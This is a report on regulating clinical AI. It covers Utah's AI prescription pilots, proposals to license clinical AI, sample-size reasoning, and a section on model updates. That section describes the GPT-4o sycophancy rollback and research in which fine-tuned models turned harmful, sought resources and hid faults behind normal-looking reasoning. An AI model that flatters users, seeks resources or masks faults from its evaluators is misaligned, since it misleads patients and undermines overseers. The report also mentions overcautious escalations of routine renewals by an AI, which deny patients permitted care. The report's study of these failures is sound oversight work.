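The 97% figure is biased in the system's favour because the second doctor reviewed only the disagreements. That review could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. A fairer test would also have the second doctor review a random sample of the renewals the first had approved.

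The choice of figure could decide whether a system advances. Nolla's pilot requires at least 95% agreement between doctors and the AI, which only the second of Doctronic's figures would meet. A sister pilot described by the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% on its first 250 cases, which neither figure would meet.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. A doctor relying on that information may not notice when the AI has failed to ask a question it should have asked. Lawyers who reviewed chatbots' legal advice were also most concerned about missing questions. The American College of Physicians has objected that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently. The state has commissioned an independent evaluation.

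About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. Doctronic's analysis rated the disagreements between doctors and the AI as a minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

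The pilot was then in its first phase and remained there in November 2026, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request. The results so far therefore show only how the AI performs when it makes recommendations to doctors, not how it performs when nobody checks a renewal before the patient takes the drug.

### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

Nolla's system makes a diagnosis and chooses a treatment, whereas Doctronic's continues treatment that a doctor has already started. To compensate, Nolla's scope of practice is much narrower. It may treat only mild to moderate acne in adults, using creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, and may not prescribe pills. It must block or escalate cases that involve severe acne, pregnancy or breastfeeding, and cases where the drugs might be unsafe.

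The pilot began on 5 October 2026, with prices starting at $4.99 a month. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review by doctors. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it is issued. From then until the 500th patient, doctors review the AI's decisions after prescriptions are issued. After that, they check a weekly sample.

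The state's own account differs in some details. In that account, two independent doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage, and the final sample is taken monthly and covers at least 10% of prescriptions. To leave the first stage, the system must reach the 95% agreement mark and must never have missed a "hard stop", such as a patient's pregnancy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets the pilot's length at twelve months from launch. Neither the state nor the company appears to have published results yet.

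### What an error-free sample proves

Suppose doctors review Nolla's first 100 prescriptions and find no serious errors. The true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence, because at that rate the chance of 100 clean results in a row is 0.97^100, or about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

This assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, the limit doubles, as the last column of the table shows.

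| Cases reviewed, with no serious error found | Highest plausible error rate | If reviewers notice half of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 250 (Doctronic's original first phase) | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's original first two phases) | 0.24% | 0.48% |

An error rate of 0.6% would mean 60 serious errors in 10,000 prescriptions. That may be tolerable for acne cream, where most mistakes cause a rash or a delay, but it would be alarming for blood thinners. The more harm an error can do, the more cases doctors need to review before they scale back their checks, yet both pilots set their thresholds at hundreds or low thousands of cases.

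The limits also apply to the average prescription, and an AI can be reliable on average but consistently wrong about one drug. If a drug accounts for 2% of the prescriptions in its group, doctors would see it about five times in the group's 250 cases. Finding no errors in five cases is compatible with an error rate of up to 45%. Doctronic's original threshold was worse for detecting such errors, since 250 patients spread over 192 drugs would have provided little more than one case per drug.

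Sampling in the final stage is good at catching common faults but poor at catching rare ones. If a service issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and doctors check 10% of them, they review 100. If a new fault affects 2% of prescriptions, the doctors have an 87% chance of seeing at least one case in the first month. By the end of that month, about 20 patients will have received a faulty prescription. But if the fault affects one prescription in 1,000, doctors would need to review about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it. That would take 30 months, and a pilot can run for at most 36.

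### When the system changes

These calculations also assume that the system stays the same, which is unlikely. Doctronic's agreement anticipates regular updates to the system's guidelines and safety settings, and the use of patients' outcomes to train it. No clause restarts the count of reviewed cases after a model update.

The gap matters because Doctronic already has a reason to change its system. Adam Oskowitz, its other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that doctors had found many escalations overcautious. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state office welcomed the caution and said it was not rushing to reduce it. But if Doctronic did make the system less cautious, cases doctors had reviewed under the more cautious version would still count towards the 250.

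Suppose a service reaches 500 cases without an error but has gone through five versions, with 100 cases each. Together, the 500 cases suggest an error rate of at most 0.6%, but only 100 of them are direct evidence about the current version, and those 100 suggest a limit of 3%. The older cases are also useful evidence if the changes between versions were small, but someone would have to show that they were. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy professor quoted by TechTarget, has warned that once an AI tool is in use, its maker may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it first received.

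In pilots like Nolla's, the company must tell the state within 24 hours of a severe adverse event or a critical system failure. Doctors then go back to approving every prescription. An update does not trigger this full review, but the same procedure could follow a significant update, before anyone is harmed.

### Who can stop the service

The AI office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. Doing so would remove Doctronic's protection, and the licensing division could then treat further renewals as unlawful. Doctronic has no licence or property right to defend, so the state could stop its renewals much faster than it could remove a doctor. In Britain, the GMC has to persuade a tribunal even to suspend a doctor temporarily.

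However, the medical board, whose members are clinicians, can only advise. The office that holds the power must also foster innovation, and it asked for help evaluating about 40 new proposals in a presentation to the board (State of Utah, *Healthcare AI*). The Associated Press reports that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene (*Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). Eric Bressman, who has proposed licensing clinical AI, calls Utah's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook" (*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, 2026).

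The presentation also listed four ways Utah might regulate medical AI in the long term. Under one, modelled on the licensing of doctors, the Food and Drug Administration would evaluate an AI's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", named after the supervised years that follow medical school, and the licensing division would keep enforcing standards afterwards. The pilots already resemble a residency in that supervision loosens as the system proves reliable. But an AI that completes its pilot has no equivalent of the full licence a doctor can hold after residency. When its agreement runs out, the old rules apply again unless the legislature or the licensing agency has changed them.

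## Proposals to license clinical AI or authorise it in stages

Proposals published between November 2025 and October 2026 would create the lasting permission that Utah's pilots lack. They differ on whether that permission should go to an AI system, a single clinical function, a company or a medical device.

### Licensing the AI system like a clinician

When Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra proposed licensing clinical AI, Congress was considering the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which would let AI prescribe drugs without a human's approval. Bressman and colleagues thought it might still be too early for AI to practise independently, but argued that licensing would regulate clinical AI more reliably than device law does.

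A table from Penn LDI matches each part of a proposed licensing scheme for clinical AI to its human counterpart. An AI system would first take "AI national board examinations", which are technical tests of defined competences. It would then complete a "residency", a supervised pilot at nationally accredited health systems with AI expertise. Its licence would list the functions it may perform, the patients it may serve and how independently it may act, with guidance on how closely a clinician should supervise each function.

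Each hospital would then choose which licensed functions to allow, much as it grants a surgeon privileges for particular operations. The hospital's AI committee would track local results and could withdraw a function or switch the model off if those results fell below a threshold.

Every year the system would have to take updated versions of its tests, and a board would review reports of its clinical performance. The board would also handle complaints, and could put the system on probation, require a patch or extra safeguards, or suspend or revoke its licence. A public database would list disciplined models and the plans for correcting them, whereas the National Practitioner Data Bank keeps doctors' names from the public.

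Bressman and colleagues would prefer a new federal board to run the scheme. Failing that, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could assess systems before launch, which would spare developers 50 separate applications, and state medical boards could handle discipline under a federal coordinating body. The obvious weakness of the second arrangement is that state boards differ widely in how often they discipline doctors. Ohio's board does so at about eleven times the rate of Indiana's, and nothing suggests that the boards would treat software more consistently. Inconsistency would also matter more for software, because a dangerous model gives the same advice in every state, including those whose boards are slow to act, whereas a dangerous doctor mostly harms patients in one place.

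In April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed the licensing approach in the medical journal JAMA. They consider it particularly important for agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks without human supervision. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman described how it might work in a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors.

The AI would first have to match or beat the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialty exams. Clinicians would then review its cases during a supervised period in the clinic. If it did well enough, it would receive a licence for a defined scope of practice in that setting. For example, the AI could interview patients and suggest what to do next, but a clinician would still have to be involved in any prescription. The licence would expire after one or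 two years unless renewed.

Bergman's team wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the federal health department, funded by developer fees. Its certificates would bind the states, but the states would still control matters such as scope of practice, supervision and enforcement. Bergman points out that a president cannot override state law by executive order alone, so the plan needs a statute. States have been considering more than 250 bills that affect AI.

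A rural clinic without doctors has nobody to supervise the AI's first cases. Doctors elsewhere could review them, and the workload would be modest. If each of 1,000 clinics needed 250 reviews, the number in the first phase of Doctronic's pilot, doctors would have to review 250,000 cases. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 21,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 12 full-time doctors.

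A clinic that cannot recruit a doctor would find it harder to monitor the AI after the supervised period. Bergman wants every institution to test an AI on its own patients, arguing that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results elsewhere. Bergman's example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting a dangerous reaction to infection. A large hospital can run such a test, but a clinic without a doctor is unlikely to have a statistician.

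### What exams written for people leave out

Bergman's requirement to reach the median on all three parts of the exam would be demanding for people. Only half of candidates would meet it if scores on the three parts were perfectly correlated, and only one in eight would if the scores were unrelated. The requirement is probably easy for AI, since even GPT-4-turbo outscored practising doctors on national exam questions in Miranda and colleagues' study.

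Exams for people also rely on assumptions that may not hold for a model. A candidate who calculates a dose correctly today will very probably do so tomorrow, and examiners have little reason to check whether a candidate would invent a laboratory result. A model could calculate doses inconsistently or invent results and still score above the median. Exam questions tend to supply the facts a candidate needs, so they do not test whether a model asks for missing ones.

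Both teams propose more than exams. The supervised period would expose the AI to real patients, who leave things out. Bressman and colleagues also propose technical tests of each competence. Examiners could design these to detect the faults of machines, for example by removing a vital fact from a question to see whether the model asks for it, or by asking the same question many times. If a model gets a dosing question wrong on 5% of attempts, asking once has a 5% chance of revealing the fault, while asking 20 times has a 64% chance. Bergman's threshold is more vulnerable to the objection because it is defined by human scores on human exams.

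### Authorising a clinical function

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, published a governance framework for agentic AI on 13 October 2026. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) places it among the guidance industry groups have produced in the absence of federal regulation.

The framework's main principle is that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an essay by the doctor Azra Bihorac. The AMA uses the word "licensure" for this authority, but a footnote defines it as permission for an AI system to work in a specified clinical capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine".

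An American doctor's licence legally covers almost any treatment, and mostly the doctor's own judgement and hospital privileges limit what they do, whereas an AI authorised to adjust blood pressure tablets would not be allowed to interpret a scan. This narrower permission suits general-purpose models, because good results on one task are weak evidence of how they will perform on another. But the licence that Bressman and colleagues propose would also list permitted functions, so the two designs are more similar in practice than their terms suggest. They differ more over the AI's status, because the AMA does not want an AI to become a practitioner.

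However, patients may raise problems outside the function an AI is authorised to perform. Someone who asks about blood pressure tablets may go on to mention dizziness, then a fall, then a headache that will not go away. An AI with a narrow authorisation is safe only if it recognises when a conversation has gone beyond that authorisation and hands the patient over. Examiners would therefore have to test the handover as carefully as the function itself.

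The AMA can't authorise or suspend clinical AI. A legislature or regulator would have to adopt the framework and decide who examines each function, monitors it and withdraws permission. Until then, that work falls to the health systems that deploy the AI, which can switch it off.

On 29 October the AMA added a brief on liability. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes it as setting out in more detail how the parties should share responsibility. The brief bases each party's share on its "authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic). Under the brief, developers are responsible for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and doctors for the clinical judgement they can meaningfully exercise.

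### Licensing the company

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, writes model bills for state legislatures. It posted version 2.1 of its AI Clinical Services Act on 25 September 2026. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed.

Bihorac's essay, which is critical of the bill, explains that a state would license a company to provide clinical services through AI. At the most independent level, the AI could diagnose, treat, triage or prescribe without a human supervising each case. When a patient relied on the service, the law would recognise a provider–patient relationship, as it does between a patient and a doctor.

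A new company would receive a provisional licence for two years and would gain a full licence when its performance matched or exceeded that of "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". That phrase resembles the test courts use to decide whether one doctor was negligent in one case. Applying it across thousands of cases would require knowing how often prudent humans make each kind of error, and good figures are scarce. In Utah, neither the state nor its medical board could show how thoroughly doctors review ordinary prescription renewals.

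The state would have 90 days to decide on an application. If it missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. The Solicitors Regulation Authority took eight months to approve Garfield AI, whose work was limited to small debts. Utah's AI office recently asked for help evaluating about 40 proposals. If that many applications arrived together, a state would have to decide one about every two days to avoid granting provisional licences automatically.

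Deadlines have a reasonable purpose, since a regulator gets blamed for approving a harmful product but rarely hears from the patients who went without a good one it delayed. But this 90-day deadline rewards companies for applying when the regulator is busiest. A legislature could keep the deadline and let overdue applications through only to a stage in which doctors approve every case.

The bill would also limit what regulators could do later. Any rule that materially restricted an AI provider's scope of practice would need two-thirds support on an advisory board appointed by the governor, so four members of a nine-member board could block it. No other licensing board could restrict reliance on the service, so a medical board that thought the service unsafe presumably could not order its own doctors to stop using it. Utah's medical board was at least free to call publicly for a suspension.

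A company that broke the rules could be fined or lose its licence. It would also be liable in civil law for harm, although non-economic damages, such as those for pain and suffering, would be capped for companies in a regulatory sandbox. Each company would have to name a doctor as medical director, but the role alone would not make that doctor professionally liable for the AI's output. Utah made a similar promise to the doctors named on Doctronic's prescriptions.

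Bihorac objects that the bill separates the decision from anyone who can answer for it. A patient can ask a doctor to explain a choice, and a regulator can examine and discipline that doctor. Under the bill, software makes the decision, the company holds the licence, and the law shields the only doctor involved. The objection is strong for patients who want an explanation, but those who want compensation may be better off suing a company with assets than an individual doctor, unless the damages cap removes most of that advantage.

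### The British plan for learner drivers

The UK has treated how to authorise clinical AI as a matter of device regulation. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations a year later.

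MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the commission's plan for staged authorisation to the L-plates on British learner drivers' cars. A new model would start work under close supervision and tight limits, and would receive fuller authorisation once shown to be safe in real use. The first users would be healthcare providers that could show they were ready for AI, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The commission had also suggested that oversight of AI able to make autonomous decisions should "mirror" the assessment of healthcare professionals, according to HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*.

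The remaining recommendations deal mostly with what happens after launch:

- The MHRA should have continuous evidence of how AI devices perform throughout their working lives.
- The public should be able to search for safety information about a particular device, including any adverse incidents.
- Manufacturers should have a process for reporting declining performance and new risks.
- The MHRA should have stronger enforcement powers, including fines for manufacturers that break the law.

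A hospital would learn more from a searchable record of incidents than from the database of disciplined models that Bressman and colleagues propose, because an incident can appear before a regulator has reached a finding. For the same reason, some listed incidents would turn out not to have been caused by the device.

The commission had some evidence that monitoring is necessary. Haris Shuaib, chief executive of Newton's Tree, which monitors AI in the NHS, told the MHRA that a system's performance can change once it is in routine use. Newton's Tree has a commercial interest in more monitoring, but the claim fits what engineers know about drift. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, which carried out research for the commission, argued that the real test would be whether the NHS has the skills and capacity to monitor AI at the scale now needed. *Reflections on the National Commission into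 the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, a comment by Cambridge University's ai@cam (2026), identifies whether institutions can monitor and learn from AI as the next problem for policy.

The UK government accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations on 6 October (*Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026), but the rules have not yet changed. Robinson's *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the government has promised only to "explore" staged authorisation, and that a full timetable is due by spring 2027. Work on monitoring is further ahead. The third phase of the AI Airlock, the MHRA's regulatory sandbox, will test ways to supervise AI devices after launch, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026).

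Device regulation covers only products that count as medical devices. HTN reports that many AI products are in Class I, the lowest-risk category, because their manufacturers classified them that way, and the commission thinks some need outside scrutiny before use. The MHRA does not treat a tool as a device if it only transcribes or summarises consultations, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to check, although a summary that omits an allergy could harm a patient. The MHRA will consult on classification in 2027.

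The American designs would need a similar boundary, because licensing restrains only those who are forbidden to act without a licence. If a developer could avoid the exams by calling its chatbot a source of health information, the law would supervise only the careful companies. Lawyers have argued for much longer about where information ends and advice begins, and UPLBench shows how often chatbots cross the line that courts have drawn.

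### Who answers for a dangerous dose

Suppose a hospital connects an AI advisor to an outdated drug database. The advisor recommends too much of a blood thinner, a doctor approves the dose while working through a long queue, and the patient has a serious bleed.

Under the plan by Bressman and colleagues, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for high-risk functions, which would surely include this one. Developers would become liable as the AI gained independence, which would happen first for low-risk functions. Under the AMA's approach, the hospital would be liable for connecting the wrong database, and the doctor would be liable only if they had a real chance to spot the mistake. Under the Cicero bill, the injured patient could sue the company providing the service if it was licensed.

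In Britain, the manufacturer and the hospital would agree in their contract who was responsible for keeping the database current. The commission hopes such contracts will spare frontline staff from "carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" (quoted by HTN). The contracts would not by themselves compensate patients, and the commission left the Department of Health and Social Care to work out redress with health bodies across the UK.

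Under the first of these rules, developers would pay only when their AI works independently, so they would gain by keeping a doctor nominally in charge, even one who approves hundreds of recommendations a day and can't examine any of them properly. The AMA's rule deals with this better, because a doctor who had no chance to catch the error would not be to blame. But it would be slower and more expensive to apply, since a court would have to establish what each party knew and could have prevented. The AMA also has an interest in rules that protect doctors from lawsuits.

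The table compares the proposals. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel's version has its own row because it ties the licence to one setting.

| Proposal | What the licence covers | Who examines | Who monitors after launch | Who can stop it | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | An AI system, for listed functions | A federal board or the FDA, with accredited health systems | A licensing board and each hospital | The board; a hospital on its own site | Clinician and institution, or the developer if the AI is more independent |
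| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | An AI system in one setting | A new federal office | The institution using it, with renewal every one or two years | The office, by refusing renewal; the institution | The institution carries much of the responsibility |
| AMA | A clinical function | Whichever body adopts the framework | The same body and the health system | The same body; the health system on its own site | Each party, for what it controls |
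| Cicero Institute | A company | The state, within 90 days | The state | The state, within the bill's limits on new restrictions | The company, with capped damages in a sandbox |
| UK National Commission | A medical device | The MHRA | The MHRA, manufacturers and healthcare providers | The MHRA | Depends on contracts; redress not yet settled |

Examining and disciplining an AI also takes different expertise from judging a doctor. A state medical board can judge whether a surgeon operated badly, but it takes engineers to decide whether a patch has fixed a model. Bergman would have the new federal office draw on specialty boards and the bodies that accredit residency programmes and hospitals. These organisations know how to assess people and institutions but have had little reason to learn how models fail. A federal office funded by developers could afford to hire engineers, whereas 50 state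 boards would compete for the same few engineers.

### Doctors' jobs and regulators' motives

Bergman acknowledges that licensing could let AI replace some of doctors' work. Bergman told Penn LDI that using AI to help existing clinicians see more patients has limited potential, because it still depends on the number of clinicians and may worsen burnout. It could not make up a shortfall of tens of thousands of doctors. Bergman called AI that handles a defined part of care with little or no supervision "the only path that actually expands capacity".

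In an August 2026 framework on AI and the role of doctors, the AMA rejected the idea that doctors can be replaced, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March went further, calling for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". In November the AMA published *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*, an article on its new policy.

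In a clinic that has already lost its doctors, the AI displaces nobody, and patients' realistic alternative is a long drive or a wait of several weeks. That argument does not apply to a city hospital that wants to cut its wage bill. Bergman's licence could allow the AI in the clinic but not in the hospital because it covers a particular setting, but only if the regulator considered local staffing when setting its scope. A licence for a function or a company would have no limit on setting unless someone added one.

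Bressman raises the subtler risk that clinicians may lose skills they no longer use, or never learn them. If AI takes the routine cases, trainee doctors will see fewer of them. The number of people able to supervise the AI, or take over when it fails, would then shrink as hospitals came to depend on it.

Supporters of the Cicero bill attribute much of this resistance to professional self-interest. The bill requires oversight to protect public health rather than "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions". Their suspicion has some basis. Lawyers complain about unlicensed legal advice more often than consumers do, and medical boards had taken no action against almost half of the doctors whom colleagues reported as an immediate danger. The criticism would be fair if a board were lenient with its own profession but strict with a competitor.

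An objector's motive does not determine whether the objection is right. Utah's AI office rejected the medical board's call for a suspension but acknowledged gaps in the patient information that Doctronic's AI receives. Nonalgorithmic adds that the bill's damages cap, two-thirds rule and insurance mandates serve the economic interests of AI companies. Weakening the regulator would only replace one interested party with another. Bihorac's better suggestion is to ask what evidence is needed for a licence and to require independent, published measurements on patients like those who will use the service.

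### Getting in and staying in

The exams, the residency and the 90-day rule all concern entry to practice. So does most of staged authorisation, even though it takes place in real clinics, because the close supervision ends when the AI qualifies. Other parts of the designs deal with continuing fitness, such as annual tests, renewal dates, local monitoring, incident reports and the power to suspend.

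An expiry date may be the most useful of these because it shifts the burden of proof to the developer. The General Medical Council must prove that a doctor is unfit before a tribunal will take away the doctor's registration. When a time-limited AI licence runs out, the developer must show that the system is still good enough, and the regulator can decline to renew it. Doctors have strong reasons to resist such a rule, since it would put their livelihoods at risk every year or two. An AI has no livelihood to lose, but its developer could lose revenue and its patients may have come to rely on it. Under the Cicero bill, by contrast, a late decision favours the company and new restrictions need a supermajority.

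Annual tests suit doctors better than software. If a developer updated its model every month, a yearly test would cover one version in twelve. A fault that appeared at a random time would go undetected for six months on average, assuming the next test caught it. Local monitoring could find it sooner, which is a good reason to let hospitals switch a model off themselves.

Probation also works differently for a machine. A doctor on probation may have to retrain or work under supervision, but remains the same person throughout. If a board orders a developer to patch a model, the result is a new version that may have new faults, so the board should retest it on more than the questions the old version got wrong. In the meantime, the board could also return the AI to an earlier stage, with doctors approving each recommendation.

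The most important choice is whether to license the company or a single version of its system. A company that replaced its entire model would keep its licence, but the evidence behind the licence would be out of date. It would also keep its disciplinary history, so it could not escape a bad record by renaming a product. A licence for a single version would match the evidence exactly but become obsolete with the next update. A regulator could license the company and separately authorise each function of each significant version, much as a hospital employs a surgeon but grants privileges for each type of operation. It would then need a rule for deciding which changes are significant. The MHRA has promised draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026.

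## Model updates: the GPT-4o rollback and rules for approving change

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model too agreeable. The update had done well in most of OpenAI's own checks. Nobody outside the company had to approve it, and the main rules on changes to AI products would probably not cover a similar update today.

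### OpenAI's update of April 2025

Developers adjust a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

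Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It could have endangered someone by supporting their wish to stop taking a medicine, or harmed their interests by
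supporting their wish to reject a reasonable settlement.

| Check before launch | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of questions | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly malicious users, but also topics such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| Conversations with expert testers | How the model came across in use | Some testers felt its behaviour was slightly off |
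| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had good figures for the GPT-4o update, but a few testers had misgivings. It launched the update because trial users liked it, and later described this as "the wrong call". No test before launch measured sycophancy, and testers were not explicitly told to look for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published rules for its models already had a section against sycophancy.

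The user trial was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward signal, it largely measured whether people liked the answers. Training had pushed the model towards answers that people liked, so the trial was likely to go well. Patient feedback is a weak check on doctors for the same reason, and many of Harold Shipman's patients admired him.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night they changed its system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. In Texas, by comparison, Christopher Duntsch kept operating for almost a year after a fellow surgeon complained to the medical board.

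Even in five days, the update could reach many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, so users had no particular reason to be careful.

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to give more weight to its expert testers. Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch even when the metrics looked good. The company also planned to offer some updates to volunteers first and to publish the known limitations of all updates, including small ones. These measures were sensible but voluntary, and a sycophancy test will not detect other faults.

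### Whether an updated model is the same practitioner

A doctor who takes a course on diabetes learns more about diabetes and otherwise practises much as before. Regulators rely on this continuity when they let years pass between checks, as the UK does with five-yearly revalidation. Changing a model in one area can also change its behaviour in others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including a claim that AI should enslave humanity. Other researchers found that training on entirely harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. Kaplan also cites a team that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

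In Kaplan's own experiment, two small open models received extra training on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The harmful advice made them more likely to seek resources for themselves and to comply with harmful requests. When one model, which could reason step by step before answering, did so, its answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. Without that reasoning, it got steadily worse as the harmful share rose.

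Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, so an operator could expose a hidden fault in an AI advisor by changing one setting, without any new training. Kaplan induced the fault deliberately, in models much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in practice. It is still a good reason to test an advisor with the settings its users will get.

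For a regulator, an updated model is the same practitioner only to the extent that somebody has shown it behaves the same way.

### Drift: when the model stays the same

Kaplan calls these changes "disposition drift", but they begin with a change to the model. Engineers use "drift" for something that can happen without one, so a check that runs only after updates would miss it.

The best-known medical example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, sold to hundreds of American hospitals. In a 2021 study, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on about 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's own figures. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. The two evaluations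 defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap, but a hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have expected far better results than Michigan got.

This model made one narrow prediction, which researchers could check against what happened to each patient. Newer systems are harder to check. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical AI that carries out tasks in several steps. Most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, past data and small expert panels, and researchers were less consistent in testing whether the results applied in other settings.

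Medical knowledge also changes while a model stays the same. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tested models on clinical guidelines that had since been revised. One condition gave the models only the clinical topic and asked for the current recommendation. Another gave them the old recommendation and the evidence from the new guideline. Comparing the results helps a deployer choose a remedy. Connecting a model to an up-to-date database may be enough if it fails only without the new evidence, but will not help if it fails even when given that evidence.

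Users change too. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examines 15,555 health conversations from the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Another AI model rated the safety of the answers. Depending on the country, 20.6% to 26.3% of the conversations contained an answer it rated high-risk. The rate rose with successive models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2.

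ChatGPT's health advice appeared to get worse with most of the updates, but this may be because people brought harder questions to the later models. Questions about symptoms and existing conditions led to high-risk answers in 33% to 48% of cases, compared with 8% to 12% for general health information. If the true rates were 40% and 10%, and the share of harder questions rose from 30% to 50%, the overall rate of high-risk answers would rise from 19% to 25% even if the model had not changed.

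Longer conversations could have the same effect, because the researchers scored each conversation by its worst answer. If every answer has a 5% chance of being high-risk, the chance that a conversation contains at least one high-risk answer is 14% with three answers and 26% with six. The study is valuable evidence of the risks real users face, but it cannot fully separate the effect of the model from that of what people asked.

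### Comparing two versions

Giving the old and new versions the same questions removes this problem. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on a fixed set of cases, which makes any change in the answers easy to see, and on a new set each time, which can include questions the developer has not prepared for.

*RADE* also proposes measuring change with D, the share of cases in which the two versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering, refusing or escalating to a human. Doctors thought that Doctronic's system had escalated about 87 of every 1,000 renewal requests unnecessarily. If the company tuned it to approve exactly those requests, D would be 8.7%. Doctors could then read the 87 changed cases instead of all 1,000, and confirm that no others had changed. But D would be zero if both versions recommended a dose and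 only the new one got it wrong, so somebody still has to grade the answers.

Some differences between versions are due to chance. In earlier research that Kaplan cites, two models gave different answers on 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. Kaplan therefore begins by comparing a version with itself to measure how much apparent change is noise.

Suppose the old version gives a harmful answer in 1% of cases, and the developer wants to know whether the new one has reached 1.5%. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of cases each version must answer is then:

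(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.015 × 0.985) / (0.015 − 0.01)² ≈ 7,700

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 7,700 cases, the old version would give about 77 harmful answers and the new one about 116, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. With 500 cases, the expected numbers would be 5 and 7.5, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

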